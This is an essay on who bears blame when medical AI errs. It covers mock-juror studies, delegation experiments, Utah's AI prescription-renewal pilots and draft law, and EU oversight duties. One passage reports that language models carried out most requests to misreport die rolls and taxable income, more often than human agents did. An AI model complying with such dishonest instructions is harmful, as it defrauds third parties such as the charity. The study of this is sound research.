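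The second study, published in 2026, varied when a radiologist saw the AI's result. According to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people read about a radiologist who found no bleed on a head scan that AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse and caused permanent injury.

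Nearly 75 per cent of participants thought the radiologist who looked once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53 per cent for the one who looked twice. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 22-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Both radiologists made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same injury, so participants must have been responding to how the radiologist worked. They may have valued an independent opinion or a second look. The study changed both at once, and a version in which the radiologist read the images twice after seeing the AI's flag would help to separate them. Either reason for blaming the radiologist less could be fair, because a second look takes effort and an independent reading can catch what the software misses. But a hospital could adopt double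 reading mainly to protect its doctors in court. Everett and colleagues found no clear overall benefit when clinicians gave their own opinion before seeing the AI's, so the practice might make jurors more lenient without helping patients much.

Jurors' reactions could also encourage doctors to defer to AI systems even when they have good grounds for disagreeing. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* reports an experiment from March 2020 in which 2,000 Americans judged a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's recommended dose of a cancer drug. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) write that American evidence shows lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting AI advice than for following it. They add that this may not apply in countries where court-appointed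 experts assess the doctor's conduct.

### What delegating does to the person who delegates

So far participants have judged events in stories. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave people a chance to cheat for real money. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and reported the results, earning one cent for a reported 1 and up to six cents for a reported 6. One group made the reports themselves, and the others had to leave the reporting to a simple program:

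- Of those who reported for themselves, 95 per cent were honest.
- Of those who wrote an exact rule for each number, about 75 per cent were honest.
- Of those who chose example data to train the program, about 50 per cent were honest.
- Of those who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent were honest.

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results among those who did.

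The last figure may exaggerate the effect. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so a person who turned it at random would look honest about 14 per cent of the time. But the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues measured how far the reports exceeded the actual rolls, so the dial probably did increase cheating.

Köbis and colleagues think that people cheat more when they can benefit from a lie without having to spell it out. This fits the finding that people cheated more with the dial than with exact rules. It does not explain why five times as many people cheated by writing rules as by reporting for themselves, since writing a dishonest rule means spelling out the lie. The researchers had not expected this result.

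Someone who turns the dial towards profit is much like the user who asked an AI for quick money. Both set a goal and leave the machine to find a dishonest way of reaching it. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed that user far less than the one who ordered the hacking, so people seem most willing to cheat in a way that attracts relatively little blame. A hospital manager could similarly tell the discharge agent to "free up beds" without asking how. If the manager can foresee that the agent will send home patients who need care, the vague instruction is no more of an excuse than an explicit order.

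Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a machine. In the dice task, they found no evidence that people requested more cheating from machines. In a second task, participants reported income subject to a tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted machines to declare 83 per cent of it and human agents to declare 85 per cent.

Humans and machines differed much more in how they responded. Human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the requests to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 95 per cent in the dice task and 60 per cent in the tax task. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may behave differently. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating more than general reminders about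 honesty did. Without such a ban, replacing a human agent with a model could remove someone who might have refused to cheat.

In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman (2025) studied selfishness by having participants divide $10 between themselves and another person. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code, but this made the task take much longer. About 35 per cent used ChatGPT, and they gave significantly less than those who did not. To test whether ChatGPT's apparent agency mattered, the researchers used an ordinary computer program for the same job in a control condition.

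Tontrup and Sprigman found that generous people, who would normally have given more, were more likely to involve ChatGPT. This makes it less likely that the result reflects the kind of people who chose to involve it. Participants who attributed more responsibility to ChatGPT were also more likely to involve it, though some may have said this to justify what they had done. Passing on a code involves almost no decision-making, so people may use an AI system to relieve their conscience even when it decides very little.

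Hüholt and Szech found that people were more likely to delegate a decision to an AI when the decision had real consequences. Participants either chose between giving one child a mosquito net and giving seven children vitamin A, or let an AI or another participant choose. In the larger experiment, 28 per cent delegated if an AI was available and 18 per cent if a person was. When some of the donations were real rather than hypothetical, delegation to the AI rose from 26 to 30 per cent, while delegation to a person fell from 21 to 16 per cent.

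Participants rated an AI's ability to make donation decisions higher when they could delegate a real donation to it (2.81 out of 5) than when the donation was hypothetical (2.63). Hüholt and Szech suggest that people convince themselves the AI is competent so they can hand over responsibility. The difference is small, and another explanation is that people think more carefully about a delegate's abilities when children's lives may depend on the choice. Participants who delegated felt less responsible than those who decided for themselves, especially if the delegate was an AI, but people who felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate in the first place.

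Delegation can also make people less selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people acted more generously through artificial agents in a game where the whole group risks a loss if its members contribute too little. Selfishness in this game can also hurt the selfish player, unlike in the dice and $10 experiments.

### Why the findings seem to conflict

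Nyilasy's participants took more responsibility when they worked with an AI system, while Hüholt and Szech's felt less after delegating to one. One likely reason is that people lose nothing by accepting responsibility for an imaginary loan, but may feel guilty about a real choice. The participants' roles also differed. Nyilasy and colleagues told participants that their team had failed, while people in the donation experiment could choose to delegate the decision. Even in the loan study, participants held themselves less responsible than a third person called Jo, by about 8 points with an AI teammate and 10 with a human one, so working with an AI did not widen the gap.

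The bank-hacking and loan studies also had different results, possibly because only the hacking story identified who had decided to do wrong. Participants blamed the AI more than the user when it chose to hack the bank, but in three of the four loan studies they assigned more responsibility to the person than to the AI, by as much as about 30 points out of 100. People mostly blame whoever chose to do wrong if they know who that was, but otherwise they may rely on their ideas about who can be responsible at all.

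The mock jurors decided only whether the radiologist had failed in a duty, and had no way to assign fault to the software's developer as well. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, adding a careless developer made the user seem less responsible for the losses. A real trial with the developer as a second defendant might therefore go better for the radiologist than the mock trials suggest.

### Whether blame follows autonomy

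In experiments, people blame an AI system more when it appears to have chosen the wrongful act itself. Making it more independent after that may change little, so blame may not shift steadily from people to machines as machines take over more of a decision. People also tend to blame an AI system less than they would blame a person for the same act.

None of these experiments varied the level of autonomy in a medical case, and most concerned deliberate wrongdoing. In the woman's case, nobody meant to send home a patient with a bleed, so participants could not look for someone who intended the harm. Researchers could test this directly by describing the same missed bleed at Levels I, II and III and having people rate the blame of the software, the doctor, the hospital and the developer on separate scales. They should also let people answer that nobody was to blame.

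If the test showed that people blamed the hospital less at Level III, a hospital could improve its reputation after an accident by stressing how independently its software had acted, even though the hospital had decided to give it that independence. The result would not mean that the hospital deserved less blame, because acting without a doctor's approval does not make software a moral agent.

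## How medical rules divide responsibility at each level

Regulators have to decide who is responsible for software's medical decisions before philosophers and psychologists agree. Their rules are concrete answers to the moral question, and we can test them on the woman's case as we would a philosopher's theory. But legal liability is also meant to compensate injured patients, so a rule may make a company pay because it can afford insurance, whether or not anyone there deserves blame.

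### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah lets companies apply to use AI in ways that the state's rules would otherwise prevent. The Utah Legislature's *Utah Code* (2024) calls the resulting contract a regulatory mitigation agreement. The first medical agreement went to Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a patient chooses from about 190 medicines, answers a few questions and pays $4.

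The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the chatbot to confirm the patient's identity, check the prescription against a pharmacy database, and ask about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. Despite the title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. The approved medicines include two blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban, so a patient like the woman with the head injury could renew her prescription through the chatbot.

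The agreement hands the decision over in three phases:

- In phase one, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- In phase two, the software sends renewals itself and a doctor reviews each one afterwards.
- In phase three, doctors review a monthly sample of 5 to 10 per cent.

Phase one resembles Level I on the American Medical Association's (AMA's) scale. The later phases are closer to Level III, because no doctor can stop a renewal before it goes out.

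Originally, phase two could begin after 250 patients and phase three after another 1,000. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions before moving to phase two, and the Office must approve the move. Under the old rule, prescriptions for allergy tablets and cholesterol drugs could have qualified the software to send out prescriptions for blood thinners unreviewed. The software must also meet benchmarks, such as how often it agrees with the reviewing doctors, but the agreement's review plan gives no target figures for them.

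Progress has been slow. Nonalgorithmic reports that patients made 2,317 requests between January and September 2026, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. If only completed renewals count towards the 250, at most two groups of medicines could have qualified by then. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from the pilot's first months, that it knew of no serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

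The agreement's first term ended in late October 2026, and the state could extend it. It apparently did, because *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) described the pilot on 4 November as still in its initial phase. The length and terms of any extension are unclear.

### When the software must ask a doctor

The software has to pass a request to a doctor if the case is too complex, the information conflicts, or the patient may be having a problem with the medicine. Patients can ask for a human at any point without giving a reason, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one of the company's doctors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires companies to treat these referrals as the tool working correctly, and writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by making fewer referrals.

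These rules depend on the data available to the software. Nonalgorithmic quotes an objection from researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Public documents do not show that the software has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes.

Suppose the woman hits her head a week before her blood thinner runs out. The chatbot asks about new medical events, but she feels fine and doesn't mention the fall, so the software renews the drug. A doctor who reviewed only her answers in phase one would also approve the renewal. Her family doctor might have seen a note from the emergency department. Reviewing every renewal can therefore catch mistakes in the software's reasoning and still miss facts the software never received. Whoever decides which records the software and its reviewers can open is best placed to fix that.

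### The name on the prescription

Every renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor employed by the company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains that this doctor approves it either directly or through a protocol that doctors set for the software, so that a practitioner is accountable for each order. Before enrolling a patient, companies must also insure themselves against malpractice claims involving AI or set aside their own money to cover them. Insurance makes it more likely that someone can pay a claim, but it doesn't determine who was at fault. The list of duties in Doctronic's 2025 agreement does not mention insurance, although Nonalgorithmic reports that the company has it.

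The Office also states that the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the agreement. The written standards may be the same, but the state's licensing division promises in the agreement not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against some of Doctronic's doctors. The promise covers a doctor who relies on the software solely by being the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient or another healthcare provider.

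This exemption could discourage good care, because a named doctor who calls a patient about a worrying answer may lose the protection, while one who never looks at the answers keeps it. The exemption probably does not cover the doctors who review renewals in phase one, since they do more than serve as the named doctor.

Patients keep their right to sue, but the *JAMA Internal Medicine* paper found that Doctronic's terms of service capped damages, required individual arbitration and denied creating a doctor–patient relationship. The Office writes that its contracts forbid companies from "broadly" disclaiming liability for medical harm, which may or may not rule out such terms. The agreement also exempts Doctronic's software from the usual requirement to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. The company must log each of the software's decisions for review, but a patient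 who cannot see the log will find it hard to question them.

Doctronic also agreed to cover the state's agencies for the cost of any claims that arise from its work. The agencies still share moral responsibility for the choice to let the software act alone. If they approved phase two carelessly, a patient could blame them for it even if Doctronic had compensated her.

### The licensing board's objections

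In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. It objected on medical grounds that every renewal requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without one a patient may spend years on the wrong treatment. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) wrote in support of the board.

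The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan beforehand, and that the board's role was advisory. The doctor's review is a fair defense of phase one, but it can't justify phases two and three, whose purpose is to remove it.

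The disagreement about those phases depends partly on what doctors do now. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic wrote that doctors often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, a chatbot that asks eight sets of questions may be more careful than the practice it replaces. Alan Smith, who chairs the board, told the Associated Press that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months. If both are true, the software would improve care for patients whose doctors renew without contacting them but worsen it for Smith's patients. The state would need to compare the software with each kind of practice to know which patients it was putting at risk.

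The board's complaint that it wasn't consulted concerns a different responsibility, that of the people who chose how much autonomy to allow. Smith described the state's attitude in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026): "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it." Officials could more easily show that they took proper care if they had asked the board first. The board has since formed a working group on AI that meets the Office regularly, but it has few outside models to follow. According to minutes published by the State of Utah, a representative of the national federation of medical boards said its guidance covered AI that assists a doctor, not AI that acts autonomously.

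### Software that diagnoses and treats

In October 2026 Utah added three pilots, for first acne prescriptions, more prescription refills, and pelvic floor therapy care plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that all three could eventually operate without human review.

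The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, lets software diagnose a patient and start a treatment, which the renewal software may not do, so its limits are narrow. The software can prescribe only certain creams and gels, and must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. At first, two doctors must independently approve each prescription. The company can apply to switch to weekly review of prescriptions already issued only if the software has agreed with doctors at least 95 per cent of the time over hundreds of cases and has never missed a mandatory stop. Later, doctors check at least 10 per cent of cases each month. A severe adverse event returns the whole system to full review.

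Agreement with doctors is an imperfect test of whether software is ready to work without them. Doctronic reports 97 per cent agreement and no adverse events, while Nonalgorithmic notes 13 renewals in which both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI over safety. Agreement could be high because the software is good or because the reviewers defer to it. If they defer, the state would be removing the doctors based on approvals that involved little judgement. The agreement rate would be more informative if doctors recorded their own decisions before seeing the software's.

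The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is less willing to test a use of AI when a wrong answer could do more harm or be harder to undo. This is a better principle than grading by autonomy alone. A rash from the wrong cream usually clears up, but the woman's arm did not recover. The pilots have excluded emergency care, so none would have let software send her home.

### What Utah's draft bill would count as review

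On 24 November 2026 the Office published draft language for a law on AI in medicine, calling it "not set in stone". Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft's three classes of system. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider makes an affirmative decision. A directive system follows an approved written protocol and acts before a provider has looked at the case. An integrated autonomous system can diagnose, start treatment or prescribe with no meaningful review. Hospitals could use the last two only under a regulatory mitigation agreement, which could not waive malpractice liability.

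Meaningful review has a strict definition. A licensed provider must evaluate the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches them, and must have the authority to change or reject it. Five things do not count:

- looking at only some of the outputs
- looking at an output once the patient has already received it
- making sure that the software worked or that someone filled in the form, and nothing more
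- letting an output go ahead unless a clinician stops it
- giving the job to a clinician who has too many cases, too little time or too little information

The fourth exclusion conflicts with the thinking behind the AMA's Level II, where a doctor's reasonable opportunity to object is her part in the decision. The two can coexist because billing codes describe a doctor's work, while the draft concerns safety and liability. If the radiologist receives an alert and the discharge goes ahead without her responding, she may have studied the scan and agreed, or she may have been with another patient. Under the draft, her silence does not count as a judgement. She may still be to blame if she saw the alert and had time to act on it.

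Here is how the woman's case would probably come out.

| How the hospital uses the software | Meaningful review? | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist has time to read the scan, then accepts or rejects the recommendation | Yes | Assistive |
| The radiologist has 72 seconds for each recommendation and must click to approve | No | Unclear |
| The discharge goes ahead unless the radiologist cancels it | No | Directive if it follows an approved protocol, otherwise integrated autonomous |
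| The software discharges her and a doctor later checks a sample | No | Directive or integrated autonomous, on the same test |

The second row is hard to classify under the draft. Nothing happens until the radiologist clicks, which suggests the system is assistive, but she has no time for meaningful review, which suggests it is autonomous. If it counts as autonomous, a hospital could change the software's class by cutting staff, without changing the code. That would be awkward to administer, but it would describe responsibility more accurately than the AMA's scale does, because a doctor who cannot examine the scan adds little to the decision.

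### Who would pay under the draft

If a clinician acts on an AI output that turns out to be wrong, a court would presume she met the standard of care, as long as the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient's lawyer could overturn this presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer.

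The legal question is close to whether the radiologist should have known about the bleed, except that the patient has to prove it. A careful radiologist would probably have noticed the thin bright line, so the patient might succeed. But she would have to persuade a jury, which would have to decide whether a "reasonable provider" also has only 72 seconds. Morally, the burden of explanation falls on the radiologist instead. On the view that overseers are strictly answerable, she owes the patient an account whether or not a court presumes that she acted properly.

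The presumption may also encourage doctors to agree with the software. It would protect a doctor who follows wrong advice, while one who rejects correct advice would have only the weaker assurance that not using AI does not by itself breach the standard of care. Mock jurors already judge radiologists harshly for dismissing a correct AI flag, so a doctor worried about lawsuits would have two reasons to follow software she doubts.

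For systems that act before a clinician's review, the law would treat whoever controls the system as a healthcare provider, whom patients could sue for malpractice. Controllers include the developer and anyone entitled, or able in practice, to put the system into use, set it up, direct it, limit it or switch it off. The patient could recover the full amount from any of them. If the woman's losses were €400,000, she could claim all of it from either the developer or the hospital, assuming the hospital counts as a controller.

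She could not collect €800,000, because compensation is a fixed amount even if blame is not.

The draft would also require hospitals to answer questions in writing about every AI tool, including which patients they use it on, who must review or overrule it, and who is told about failures. A hospital that had to specify which patients might notice that many of them took blood thinners. However, hospitals would depend on developers for some of the answers, and from 28 December a federal rule will stop requiring disclosure of how the predictive tools in certified health record systems were built and how they perform.

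### What doctors, hospitals and developers want

In November 2026 the AMA asked for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance (Bettelheim 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). Under its proposal, a hospital, insurer or vendor that requires doctors to use a particular product should be responsible for the resulting errors.

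The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in moving liability elsewhere, but its argument about compulsory use is strong. A radiologist who must use software she cannot test lacks much of the control and knowledge that blame requires. The "as intended" test is weaker. If the instructions tell her to read every scan herself but the hospital gives her 72 seconds, she cannot use the product as intended and could lose the protection because of a workload the hospital set.

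Disclosure could also increase doctors' responsibility. If a developer has told a radiologist plainly that its software misses thin bleeds, she has less excuse for trusting the software's all-clear.

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, because hospitals find it hard to detect flaws in a product they cannot inspect. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the Food and Drug Administration to keep its current approach and avoid monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. Because the developer knows how it built the software and the hospital knows which patients came back with a bleed, neither can reasonably leave all the monitoring to the other.

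Contracts can move liability in ways that have little to do with fault. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Such a clause may be fair if the doctor can check the software's result, but otherwise it changes who pays without giving the doctor any more control.

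### The European duty of oversight

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 instead regulates the position of the person who oversees the system. Developers of high-risk systems, including much medical software, must design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system. Organisations that use the systems must assign overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

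The Act does not generally require a person to approve each output. Software that discharged the woman unless someone objected might comply, provided the overseer could actually intervene. Under Utah's draft, however, a chance to object would not count as review. The European duty fits the control condition well because it concerns what the overseer can do. But a hospital could train a doctor and give her a stop button without anyone considering the woman's scan.

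### Whether the named doctor is a moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish named the "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame for a system they barely control, which protects the system and those behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had signaled a valve to close. The valve was stuck open, and much of the blame fell on the operators the light had misled.

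In phase one of Utah's prescription renewals, the doctor can refuse each renewal, so she is not a crumple zone (someone blamed for failures she had little control over) if she has enough time and information. By phase three, doctors see at most one renewal in ten. If the software wrongly renews a blood thinner for a patient who has just hit her head, the doctor named on the prescription has probably never heard of the patient. According to ABC News, Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz hopes such software will let doctors manage thousands more patients than they can today. Each doctor would then have very little control over any one case.

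It is less clear whether the doctor named as prescriber also takes the blame. The state has promised not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber, and the company must have money to pay claims. But patients can still bring malpractice claims. The state's own explanation of who is accountable points to the doctor, and patients who read her name on the bottle will probably think she made the decision. Both encourage people to see her as the person at fault.

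One reply is that she took on duties when she accepted the role. She freely agreed to have thousands of prescriptions issued under her name, and patients rely on it. This reply is convincing if she helped to write the protocol, can read the records and can have the software stopped. She then has duties she can carry out, such as insisting that the chatbot ask about recent falls, and she can fairly be blamed for neglecting them.

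It is less convincing if she can do none of these things, because accepting a role cannot give her a power that the company withholds. She may still have been wrong to accept if she knew that patients would take her name as a sign that a doctor was watching, much as a driver with epilepsy is wrong to drive. But she would then be to blame for lending her name rather than for misjudging the patient, and that blame falls at least as heavily on the company that designed a role without power and the state that approved it.

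Utah's draft could reduce the problem by making the developer answerable as a provider, so that a patient need not pursue the doctor. But it could also create a new problem, because the wording that Nonalgorithmic quotes treats anyone with the practical ability to disable the system as a controller. A company that gave the named doctor a working stop button might expose her to a claim for the patient's entire loss. It is reasonable to hold her responsible for how she uses the button, but if doctors have to fear ruin just for having one, sensible doctors will ask for roles that don't include it.
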